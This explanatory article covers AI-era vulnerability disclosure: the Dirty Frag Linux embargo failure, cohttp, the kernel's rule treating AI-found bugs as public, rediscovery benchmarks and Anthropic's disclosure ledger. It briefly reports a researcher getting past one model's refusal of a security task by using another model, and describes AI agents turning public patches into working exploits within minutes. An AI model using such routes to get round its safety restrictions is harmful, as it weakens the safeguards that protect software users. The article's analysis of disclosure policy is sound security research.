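Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. On 7 May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaws, reported them to the companies and volunteers who package Linux, and they agreed to keep the details secret for five days. Four hours later Kim published everything, before most of them had a fix to offer. The secrecy agreement failed because a patch for one of the flaws was already public when the embargo began.

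### Nine days in spring

The episode began with Copy Fail, an earlier flaw of the same kind. According to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori discovered the flaw, which affected every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017. UCLA's notice to staff and students (2026) says that the kernel's security team received the report on 23 March and that developers committed a fix in public on 1 April. Copy Fail became public on 29 April, and a working exploit was available within a day.

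By then the fix had been visible for 28 days, but several distributions had not shipped it, perhaps because they did not know that it mattered. Openwall's (2026) log of reports to linux-distros, the distributors' private list, has no entry for Copy Fail in March or April. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* describes frustration among Linux developers at the early publication. UCLA's notice mentions attacks by 30 April, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 1 May.

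Lee's work led Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar mistakes, and Kim soon found two. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) says that Kim reported them to the kernel's developers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the public Linux networking mailing list. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the first flaw nine hours after Kim did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Copy Fail becomes public |
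| 29–30 April | Kim reports the two Dirty Frag flaws and posts patches |
| 5 May | Developers add the fix for the first flaw to the public networking code |
| 7 May, 15:01 UTC | Kim tells linux-distros, with an embargo to 12 May |
| 7 May | A developer known as SiCk publishes an exploit for the first flaw |
| 7 May, 18:59 UTC | Kim publishes both flaws and an exploit that combines them |
| 8 May | No released kernel yet contains a fix for the second flaw |
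| 13 May | Fragnesia, a related flaw, becomes public |

The distributors had planned for the possibility that the embargo would end early. The Linux.org forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (f33dm3bits, 2026) quotes Kim's timeline, according to which Kim would publish the exploit if a third party published one during the embargo. When that happened, Kim consulted the distributors and released the document at their request.

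### Whether anyone broke the embargo

Kim told the public oss-security list that the embargo "has now been broken". Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) repeated the phrase, and Help Net Security called the publication a leak.

About four hours after Kim's release, SiCk's *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) gave a different account. A kernel maintainer's fix had appeared in the public networking code, and Brad Spengler, a security developer who watches kernel changes closely, had then publicly described it as the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk read the change, recognised the flaw and wrote an exploit. SiCk had not spoken to anyone on linux-distros, did not know about the 12 May date and had not seen Kim's document. The message ends with an apology to Kim. SiCk was less apologetic in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers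 premature Linux LPE disclosure*, saying "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". SiCk also said that no AI was involved.

SiCk's account is more convincing. It rests partly on SiCk's word, but the published exploit covered only the flaw whose fix was already in the public code, and someone who had seen Kim's message to the distributors would have known about both flaws. Kim also described the publisher as an unrelated third party, which is compatible with SiCk's version. SiCk spoke for only one of the exploits then in circulation, so somebody else may have leaked something, but a leak isn't needed to explain what happened. Sam James of the Gentoo distribution thanked SiCk in the same thread for correcting the record (James, 2026).

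An embargo can fail because someone who agreed to it is careless. According to jericho.blog, Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on a set of flaws called LogoFAIL eight days early in 2023, apparently by mistake. Better handling of confidential information would have prevented that, but Dirty Frag, like Meltdown, became known through public code.

### What a public fix reveals

Anyone can read a kernel fix once a developer posts it to a mailing list, but it protects users only after they install it and restart their machines. In between, a maintainer adds it to the code for one part of the kernel. From there it goes into the main kernel and then into the stable versions that distributors use to build and test packages.

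The embargo therefore covered only the explanation of why the change mattered. The linux-distros administrators objected to this practice in 2022 but have since become slightly more lenient. According to Openwall's log, it can be "not-too-unreasonable" to keep the details private briefly when a public fix does not reveal its importance.

Relying on that was unwise in May 2026, because everyone had just learned from Copy Fail what kind of mistake to look for, the pattern Ozment described in 2005. Spengler often links to a kernel change without comment, and regular readers take this as a sign that the change fixes a security flaw. According to jericho.blog, hundreds and probably thousands of researchers check open-source changes for security fixes, and others use tools to extract the same information from Apple's and Microsoft's patches.

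Still, most embargoes on the list seem to last about as long as planned. The median length for the 139 reports from January to October 2026 was 6.73 days. Two other kernel embargoes, planned for five days in June and July, ran for 4.8 and 5.1 days. But another, which began on 14 May and was due to end on 20 May, lasted less than three and a half hours. The log doesn't show how safe users were during the embargoes that lasted as planned, since an attacker who reads a fix has no reason to announce it.

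### Ten minutes in August

Three months later, a much smaller project had even less time. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. Cohttp had a flaw that could let a visitor read files the server was not meant to share. A user found it with Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and reported it privately. CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the report to 11 August, the public proposal of a fix to 14 August and the release to 20 August.

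Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, says he proposed the fix in public so that more people could check it. Public review is normal for such projects and usually takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that tried to exploit this kind of flaw, and he concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. Scanners send similar requests to websites all the time, so one server's logs don't prove this, but the timing and the match with the flaw are some evidence for it.

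Before he looked at the details of the report, he had also run a test in which he pointed an AI agent at the affected code and told it only roughly what sort of problem to look for. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems. His agent then produced a working exploit against a test server in under a minute. An attacker with the same hint could have done this before any fix was public.

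"Rumour" slightly understates the hint, which gave both the code to search and the type of mistake, though a careless question on a mailing list might reveal about as much. Madhavapeddy cites a test by Fang and colleagues in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their public descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. Newer models need less help, but the comparison shows why keeping a flaw's general outline secret can matter as much as keeping its details secret.

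Attackers had six days between the visible fix and the release. Users of distributions had to wait longer, and at the end of August Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed all of its cohttp packages as vulnerable. Madhavapeddy argues that fixing vulnerabilities has not sped up along with finding them, because writing a patch that breaks nothing else is more work. Willison (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

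Checking a fix in private would have hidden it for longer, but fewer people would have looked for mistakes in it, and the sequel to Dirty Frag showed how easily a fix can go wrong.

### Missing fixes, attacks and Fragnesia

When Kim published, users of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, Amazon Linux and several other distributions had no fix to install. The next morning Greg KH (2026), in *Dirty Frag*, wrote for the kernel's security team that the latest stable versions fixed the first flaw but no released version fixed the second. Administrators could protect a machine by switching off the affected parts of the kernel, but this disabled some encrypted network connections and a shared file system, which some organisations depend on.

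Users in the Linux.org thread found both fixes in new Fedora and Debian kernels by about 9 May, three days before the embargo was due to end.

On 8 May Microsoft reported limited attacks that might have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, but it couldn't tell which, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Both flaws require an attacker to already have some access to the machine, so they are serious for shared servers and for companies where an attacker has taken over an account, but much less serious for a home computer with a single user.

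On 13 May, William Bowling of the security firm Zellic and his colleagues published Fragnesia, a flaw they had found with the firm's AI auditing tool (Help Net Security, *Fragnesia*). Like the first Dirty Frag flaw, it gives a user full control of the machine, and it is in the same networking code. Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, passed on to the oss-security list Kim's analysis that the 5 May fix had "accidentally activated" the flaw. By that account, it had been exploitable for about nine days, and people who promptly installed the Dirty Frag fix had made their machines vulnerable to it.

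V12, the group that released the Fragnesia exploit, said instead that every kernel affected by Dirty Frag was vulnerable to Fragnesia. Schaumann (2026) asked in the same thread which account was right. Either way, a machine with the Dirty Frag fix was still open to attack until it had a second fix. Schaumann also objected that V12 appeared to have put the exploit online without warning the kernel's developers or the distributors. The bad Meltdown patches came out of months of secret work, and the Dirty Frag fix came from a few days of work in the open, so neither approach guarantees a sound fix.

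*Linux kernel* (Solar Designer, 2026) reports that more variants followed, and that by 21 May the networking developers had merged a patch for four of them, all published between 13 and 15 May. Sultan Alsawaf, a colleague of Solar Designer's at CIQ, had found one of the four with Claude Opus 4.6, even though the model's normal restrictions on security work were still in force. Solar Designer suspected that V12 had based another on Alsawaf's public post. Kim expected more variants and advised users to leave the affected parts of the kernel switched off for now.

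Keeping the embargo for the full five days probably wouldn't have prevented this. Fragnesia came out a day after the embargo was due to end, and it took many people looking at the public fix to find it and the other variants. If the embargo had held, the distributors would probably have released the same faulty fix on 12 May.

### Whether no embargo would have been better

The day after Kim's release, Joshua Peisach argued on the kernel's mailing list that giving up embargoes would make matters worse. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, accepts that a flaw in public code is public in theory, but argues that somebody still has to look for it and that publication draws a wide audience to a flaw few people knew about. Peisach's example was Dirty Frag, which went onto GitHub and got its own web domain when there was no patch.

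Copy Fail supports this. Its fix had been public for four weeks when attacks were first reported, within about a day of the exploit's publication, though quieter attacks could have gone unnoticed before then. The argument is also strong for the second Dirty Frag flaw, because nobody else had published an exploit for it and its patch was not yet in any released kernel. Yee Ching Tok of the SANS Institute, quoted by Help Net Security, wrote that neither flaw was reliable enough alone but that the pair worked on most distributions. However, SiCk got full control with the first flaw alone on recent versions of Ubuntu, Debian and Arch, so the pair's advantage may have been smaller than Tok's account suggests.

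The opposing view is that secrecy protects users only from people who haven't read the fix. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, wrote on Openwall's public mailing list in late April that embargoes now work against security because, while nobody acts, users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem.

If the embargo had held, users would have gone five days without a fix, exposed to an unknown number of people who had understood the patches. Publication left them without a fix for about two days, exposed to everybody. By this rough comparison, the embargo would have been better only if a day under embargo did less than two fifths as much harm as a day after publication. That is plausible for the second flaw but doubtful for the first, which SiCk had already made public by releasing an exploit.

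The embargo lasted only four hours, too short to do much good or harm. The delay before it was more damaging. Kernel policy is that finders should not contact the linux-distros mailing list until maintainers have accepted a fix, and Kim told the distributors on 7 May, two days after the fix entered the public code. Fedora and Debian then needed about two days to produce their kernels. If Kim had told them on 5 May, they might have had fixes ready when SiCk published.

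Kim could also have published a warning and instructions for disabling the affected code, and held back the combined exploit until the fixes were out. Peisach's objection applies mostly to publishing the exploit, since administrators can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. But Peisach was arguing against Linus Torvalds's broader proposal that the kernel should treat any flaw found with AI as public from the start.

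## The Linux kernel's rule that AI-found flaws are public

The kernel's developers adopted Torvalds's proposal within two weeks. Anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must now treat it as already public and report it openly instead of through the private security list. Only the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, stays private. The reporter mentions that it exists, and maintainers can ask for it.

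The Linux kernel's security team justifies the rule by saying that, in its experience, bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters must follow the rule even when they have good reasons to think nobody else knows of a bug. They also lose the week of secrecy that the kernel normally allows for a finished fix, because developers release fixes for public bugs immediately.

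The instructions are not entirely consistent. In one place the team assumes that reports of AI-found bugs will appear on a public list, but in another it tells AI assistants to send the patch to the public list and the report and reproducer only to the maintainers. People who follow the second instruction will publish a fix without explaining it, and Dirty Frag showed how quickly a reader can work out what such a fix is for.

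### The argument among kernel developers

The rule began as a narrower proposal. On 3 May 2026 Tarreau sent the kernel's mailing list a patch that defined which bugs count as security bugs, because automated tools were flooding the private list. Three days later, in the thread that Peisach later joined, Torvalds replied that the patch should go further. He argued that a bug found with standard AI tools, without special hardware or a government's resources, is not secret. In his view, secrecy is the only reason to have a private list, so such a bug doesn't belong there, and handling it privately only makes it harder to fix.

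Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools to find bugs that nobody else had found, and believed that luck and how a person uses the tool matter a great deal. He suggested an exception for reporters who were fairly confident that nobody had repeated their work, but expected most reporters to claim it because most wrongly thought they had done something exceptional. The final text, which Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* attributes to Tarreau, has no such exception.

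Greg Kroah-Hartman, the "Greg KH" who had announced the incomplete Dirty Frag fixes, said he would "violently agree" with Torvalds. He gave two reasons: there were many duplicate reports, and AI companies feed what their models produce back into training, or at least monitor it, which in his view makes the data public. The second reason is weak for short embargoes. Colleagues of Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model.

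Peisach feared that early publication would draw attention to little-known bugs, and compared such a bug to a needle in a haystack that somebody still has to search. Tarreau replied that the security team had seen about one duplicate report a day in the previous week, and that some bugs had been reported three times. He had also asked a model on his own computer to search the kernel's whole networking code for one class of bug, and it found a recently published one without any further hint. Tarreau concluded that if one person finds a bug with AI, somebody else very likely will too, and that criminals may have been using such bugs for weeks or months.

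Rescorla's comparison between private and public attacks applies here. Even if Tarreau is right and a few criminals already have the bug, publication tells everyone else. Tarreau's answer was to withhold reproducers, which slows down unskilled attackers, who he thinks do the most damage. This protects only partially, because a capable model may be able to write a reproducer from the public description.

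Torvalds announced the rule on 17 May. He said the security list had become almost unmanageable because of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" (GamingOnLinux, 2026). People on the list spent their time forwarding reports or replying that developers had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier. Those late reports support a rule that saves labour, but they aren't evidence that secrecy fails, because the fixes were already public. Secrecy also causes some of the duplication, since reporters can't see what others have sent to a private list, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* explains.

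### Coordinated disclosure in the LLM age

A similar argument had been running on the public oss-security list since 28 April. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that any flaw found by a large language model (LLM) would be easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws in secret, although OpenStack allows embargoes of up to 90 days. The flood of private reports was leading to accidentally broken embargoes, and developers were using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were still secret. Many more people could help if the reports were public.

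Other participants agreed. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, had seen independent groups report the same flaw during its embargo. Tarreau (2026) argued that the model's strength hardly matters, because a determined person can run a small model several times and help it search further.

Dahlman (2026) disagreed. He thought it mattered whether someone had found the flaw by running a small free model on a Mac Mini or Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search. He also doubted that public reporting would produce fixes faster. AI has made it much easier to find flaws than to repair them, so an urgent public report interrupts people who are already behind on repairs.

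In a later reply, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, argued that AI makes it more important for everyone who ships a piece of software to release a patch at the same time, because models can turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. How much this matters depends on how users update their software. Some of Bagnall's colleagues are engineers who seem to plan OpenStack upgrades full-time, while their own workstations update smaller programs automatically.

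Bagnall's argument supports a few days of secrecy while distributors prepare, but not months while a vendor writes the fix. The kernel's rule allows neither for AI-found bugs. After Dirty Frag became public, Fedora and Debian needed about two days to build new kernels. If a model can write an exploit from a patch within hours, users of those systems will be exposed for most of the time their distributors need to build a fixed kernel.

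### What other projects chose

Few other projects went as far as the kernel. The table lists what changed in 2026:

| Project | What changed | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | AI-found bugs go to public lists | The reproducer |
| curl, a file transfer program | From 26 October, people report minor flaws publicly | Flaws of high or critical severity |
| dnsmasq, which runs on many home routers | Developers fix most bugs in public at once | Serious flaws, until vendors have patches |
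| BIND, a DNS server | Security releases every month instead of at most every quarter | Each flaw and its fix, until the release |
| CPANSec, which coordinates reports about Perl modules | Default embargo cut from 28 days to 14 | Each flaw, until a fix or the deadline |
| Samba | Very little | As before |

At a conference in May, developers of the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, which translate website names into numerical addresses, described how AI was affecting their work. PowerDNS had already published 30 flaws in 2026, compared with 8 in all of 2025, and Unbound had published 11, compared with 3. One slide in *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026) reads "Embargos not upheld" and gives the reason that somebody else may rediscover what an LLM has already found.

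BIND's developers, though, still write fixes in a private repository and publish them just before a release, according to *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) from ISC, which maintains BIND. They also still warn some users early about severe flaws. But they now publish tests that reproduce each flaw along with its fix, because people can mostly find these tests with an LLM anyway. The kernel's developers hold such tests back because kernel bugs can become public before a fix exists.

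curl's developers divide flaws by severity. They acknowledge in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that public handling gives attackers "a slightly longer window of opportunity", and they accept this only for flaws below high severity. More than 90% of the reports they have received in recent years fell below that level. AI users already examine every published fix for mistakes and similar flaws nearby, and the developers hope that openness will move this scrutiny to before the release. Silvanovich's argument for ignoring severity has less force here, because curl's developers were deciding whether to publish before a fix exists.

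For Perl, CPANSec set a 14-day limit on delaying publication, though authors can ask for an extension. It thought immediate publication would be unfair to volunteer authors, and a long delay would be unfair to users whom attackers might already be targeting.

Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bargain between finders and maintainers has changed. Maintainers once owed finders a quick response because finders offered rare insight and kept quiet about it. Now maintainers can run the same AI models as finders, and the hard part is working out which results are real. Valsorda still expects projects to make exceptions for extremely severe flaws and for finders with a good record.

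### How often people report the same flaw

The best estimate comes from Bagnall, who said that people report "maybe a third of valid security bugs" in Samba more than once. This is one developer's impression, given without a count or time period. By comparison, the 2017 Harvard study found a rate of 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android.

dnsmasq provides a small count. Its maintainer, Simon Kelley, announced six serious flaws on 11 May, after weeks of removing duplicate reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation*, reposted the announcement with the list of finders. Four people or teams had reported one of the flaws and two had reported another, while the remaining four had one finder each. That is also a third, but six flaws can't establish a rate. They were also the flaws Kelley judged serious enough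 for advance warning, and serious flaws may attract more finders.

The other reports show that duplicates are common, but not what share of reports they make up. Lang gave no numbers, and Tarreau's one duplicate a day would be 20% of five daily reports but only 2% of fifty. People reported the same flaw to curl several days in a row, and Tarreau saw the same at HAProxy, a program he maintains that spreads traffic across servers, according to etn.se's *New problem*. In the oss-security thread, the company ROI AI objected that it had sent about a dozen flaws to one major project without being told that any were duplicates. That is also weak evidence, because overloaded maintainers may not reply.

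Some of the increase since 2017 must come from more people searching. Even if each scan has only a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, eight independent scans together have a 34% chance of finding it. Maintainers can therefore see many duplicates even when a single model does badly in a test.

### Two experiments

Unlike the maintainers' reports, the experiments have a known number of attempts. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) chose six flaws that Anthropic had found, or very probably found, with Claude Mythos Preview in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and the video software FFmpeg. Three models each had three attempts at every flaw. They received the source file that contained it, or both files in FreeBSD's case, but no description of the flaw and no internet access. An attempt counted as a success only if the model identified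 the flaw that the public patch had fixed.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts and found two of the six target flaws, the FreeBSD flaw all three times and one FFmpeg flaw twice. It also found another of the FFmpeg flaws while looking for a different one in the same file. A model that the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. But the paper's identifier for Opus belongs to a Claude model from May 2025, so GPT-5.5 may have been the only recent model in the test. Every model missed the OpenBSD flaw, the Linux flaw and one of the FFmpeg flaws.

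Each attempt in the test had a small budget, and GPT-5.5's 18 attempts cost a total of about $61. Anthropic's own search ranked files and ran many workers in parallel. A determined attacker could also make far more than three attempts, and newer models have come out since.

The second experiment used weaker models and many more flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 flaws that AISLE, which sells AI security tools, had found with its own system. Ten cheap models, five of them open-weight, scanned the relevant files four times each. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in at least one of its four passes, and the weakest found 38.

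Four passes found 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass. One pass from each of the four best models did slightly better, finding an average of 68 flaws. The gain from repetition supports Tarreau's claim that persistence can make up for a weak model. The gain from variety counts against an embargo, because people with different tools together find more flaws than any one of them does.

Results varied widely around that average, though. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, while none found 11 others. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of most of the kernel. GPT-5.5 found a similar share, two out of six, also in C code. Dahlman's distinction therefore seems right. Some AI-found flaws are practically public already, and others would probably stay secret for the length of a normal embargo. The kernel's rule treats both kinds the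 same way, partly because reporters are bad at telling them apart.

AISLE's staff designed the benchmark and chose flaws that a similar AI system had already found, which favours rediscovery. The flaws were public, so some models may have seen them in training. An AI judge decided which findings matched, and nobody checked its decisions.

### What it means to be given the file

Both experiments started each model at the right code, whereas a real attacker has to search the whole project. The success rates therefore overstate the chance that a single blind search of the same effort would find a given flaw. They better measure whether a model recognises a flaw when it reads the right code.

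But finding the right file may not be expensive. Four passes of GPT-5.6 luna over all 95 flaws cost $128, or about 34 cents per flaw per pass. At that rate, an attacker could run one pass over a project with 1,000 groups of files of similar size for about $340, without knowing in advance which file to open.

Sorting the results is a larger burden than paying for the scan. Even in files known to contain a flaw, the models in HoF-Bench reported three or four different problems for every target they found. Most files in a whole project contain no serious flaw, so the share of useful results would be much lower, though neither experiment measured it. BIND's developers judged fewer than 10% of the reports they received to be valid security flaws. Valsorda expects attackers to have the same problem, which would slow them down more than the price of the scan.

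Tarreau's test on his own computer partly fills the gap, because his model searched all of the networking code rather than just one file. But he had told it what class of bug to look for, and he mentioned one success without saying how many false alarms the model also raised.

### What a higher rate does to an embargo

Suppose that a third of flaws have a second finder within 90 days. The 90 days are an assumption, since Bagnall gave no period. The formula for hidden exposure then gives:

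$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1 - 1/3)}{90} \approx 0.0045 \text{ per day}, \qquad H(90) \approx 16 \text{ days}, \qquad H(30) \approx 2 \text{ days}$$

A 90-day embargo produces eight times as much exposure as a 30-day one, because exposure grows with roughly the square of the embargo's length. CPANSec's cut in embargo length from 28 days to 14 reduces exposure from 1.7 days to 0.4. This strongly supports the shorter deadlines that Project Zero will introduce.

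The formula assumes that rediscovery is equally likely on every day. The kernel team's experience is different, since it often receives duplicates on the same day. In the last column of the table, every second finder discovers the flaw on the first day of the embargo and nobody finds it later:

| Length of embargo | 20% within 90 days (Android, 2017) | A third within 90 days | A third on the first day |
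|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.06 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 14 days | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 90 days | 9.3 | 16 | 30 |

If duplicates arrive at once, even a week of secrecy does more harm than two days of exposure. Shortening the embargo still reduces exposure, but only in proportion to the embargo's length.

Public handling exposes users from the day of the report until they can get a fix. If that takes five days, public handling is better than a 90-day embargo at either of the higher rates. It is better than a 30-day embargo only if duplicates arrive almost immediately. Even then, a 14-day embargo is slightly better, and it is much better if rediscovery is spread out. The kernel's developers can often fix a bug within days, so the rule makes sense for them if the alternative is weeks of private discussion. The numbers don't show that the rule is better than a private fix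 followed by a prompt release, as at BIND.

This comparison still treats a day when a flaw is public as no worse than a day when it is secret, which makes secrecy look worse than it is. But secrecy can also delay the fix, as Stanley found when reports overwhelmed the few people allowed to see them. curl's developers don't expect openness to reduce the work per flaw, but they hope more people will share that work. No project has yet published figures comparing how long its fixes took before and after it started handling flaws in public.

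### Whether honest duplicates measure attackers

All this evidence concerns people who report what they find. Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the oss-security thread that it is enough to act on, because if several honest people have found a flaw with similar tools, a malicious user could have found it too and would not report it. He suggested that maintainers could drop an embargo and fix the flaw faster when they receive a duplicate report. That would fit the experiments better than a blanket rule, because flaws that are hard to find would stay private. It wouldn't save the kernel team any work, though, since somebody would still have to read every private report.

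Duplicate reports show how easily people with AI tools can find a flaw, but exposure also depends on how many of those people are attackers. If attackers search a project one tenth as hard as honest reporters, a 90-day embargo leads to slightly less than 2 days of hostile exposure instead of 16, and a 30-day embargo leads to about five hours. If they search equally hard, the full figures apply. Nobody knows the ratio of attackers' effort to reporters', and it surely varies between projects.

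Honest reporters have reasons to search that attackers don't share. Špaček and colleagues joke that CVE, the label for a registered flaw, stands for "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer", because some people mainly want credit for many of them. These people report trivial flaws that no attacker would bother with, and many of the duplicates may be flaws like these. Attackers want flaws they can use, and may spend far more effort on one valuable target than a volunteer would.

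Records of real attacks give some indirect evidence about whether attackers rediscover embargoed flaws as often as honest reporters do. If they did, the share of exploited flaws attacked before publication should have grown, but Lbath and colleagues found no such growth between 2022 and 2026. Unnoticed attacks never reach CISA's list, so the rate at which attackers rediscover flaws could still have risen. But these figures don't support the assumption that attackers find embargoed flaws as often as honest reporters.

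## Anthropic's disclosure of thousands of AI-found flaws

Anthropic searches open-source software for flaws. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and it knew of patches for 629. Two weeks later it announced much shorter disclosure deadlines. Its programme is a good test of how deadlines work when a finder can report flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

### From candidate to report

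Anthropic (2026) describes its process for finding and reporting flaws on a public dashboard. Claude models search code and produce candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws that no one has checked yet. Many come from the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Six outside security firms check some of the candidates, giving priority to those that look most severe. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether the flaw is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some unchecked candidates straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

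| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without one | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Maintainer has replied | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but this measure is generous because it includes already-reported flaws and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers can be stricter. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that curl's maintainers received five findings from Mythos Preview and confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high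 or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

The table also implies that up to 4,147 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported to maintainers. Some must be duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many real flaws because it lacks the capacity.

### Committing to a finding without revealing it

Anthropic publishes a ledger of 7,349 entries, one for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry contains only a date and a hash, which lets Anthropic prove later what it had found without giving attackers the details in the meantime.

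A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone who has the document can compute the string, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the document, or to write a second document with the same string. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string.

For each finding, Anthropic writes a file containing the project, the location of the flaw, the severity ratings, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the code that demonstrates it. It first publishes only the file's SHA-3-512 hash, then normally publishes the file when the embargo ends. A reader can then hash the file and compare the result with the ledger. If they match, Anthropic had this exact text when it posted the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the order of the fields and the spacing, because otherwise two people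 could get different hashes from the same information.

The file stays secret only if nobody can guess its contents. If it contained only the project's name and the type of flaw, an attacker could hash every likely combination and look for a match. The file also contains a long description and a hash of the demonstration code, which make guessing infeasible.

After Anthropic sends the report, it adds the severity ratings and discovery date to the entry. It names the project and the type of flaw only after the disclosure period ends.

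The scheme could date findings more precisely than it does. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was first published, which is the only date outsiders can check. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice by about September, so in practice outsiders can date a finding only to within weeks or months.

A hash also can't show that a flaw is real. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings, more than the 202 marked as fixed, and took this as a reason to doubt the 91.4% accuracy rate Anthropic was reporting at the time. But Anthropic also withdraws a hash when it edits a finding's details or learns that the flaw was already known, so many of the withdrawals may not be false alarms.

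### Why the count of patches may be too low

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to scan the project's code with Claude to find the patch, and it probably misses some. Anthropic also counts only patches that arrive after its report, and many of its reports were recent.

Even so, 629 patches for 5,087 reports is a patch rate of 12%. If Anthropic had missed as many patches as it found, about three quarters of the reported flaws would still be unfixed. The patch count includes fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not anyone has installed them.

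### How reports reach maintainers

Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that led to a fix across several programmes. Some programmes send maintainers a few selected reports, and others send reports in bulk. OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, is part of the routine of projects that have joined it.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Part of the project's routine | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
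| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel automatically | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after a firm's review | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI security company | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
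| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

(The split of Anthropic's reports differs from the dashboard's by nine, though the total is the same.)

Selected reports and OSS-Fuzz reached rates of 58% to 94%, while bulk reports reached only 5% to 26%. The low rate isn't specific to AI, since syzbot was sending bulk reports to kernel developers before language models could find flaws.

Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the way a report arrives can't explain the whole gap. The difference in targets alone could explain much of it. Project Zero reports mostly to companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which employ people to fix flaws, while Anthropic reports to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

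The age of the findings matters too. Garrity's figures imply that about 2,500 findings had reached maintainers by the end of August. If that count was complete, about half of the findings in Anthropic's November total were less than ten weeks old. Project Zero's reports were between one month and three years old when Schoen counted the fixes.

The gap between Anthropic's two groups, 25% and 5%, seems to strongly support human review. The age of the reports doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the direct reports were probably older. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 direct reports, 35% of November's direct total, and 467 reviewed reports, 25% of November's reviewed total.

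Severity is a better explanation. In May, only about 16% of the direct reports were rated high or critical, compared with about three quarters of the reviewed ones. Overworked maintainers would sensibly leave minor flaws for later, whether or not the reports had been reviewed. Unreviewed reports also take longer to handle, since a maintainer must first find out whether the flaw is real. Nobody has separated the effect of severity from the effect of review.

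### The queue before the report

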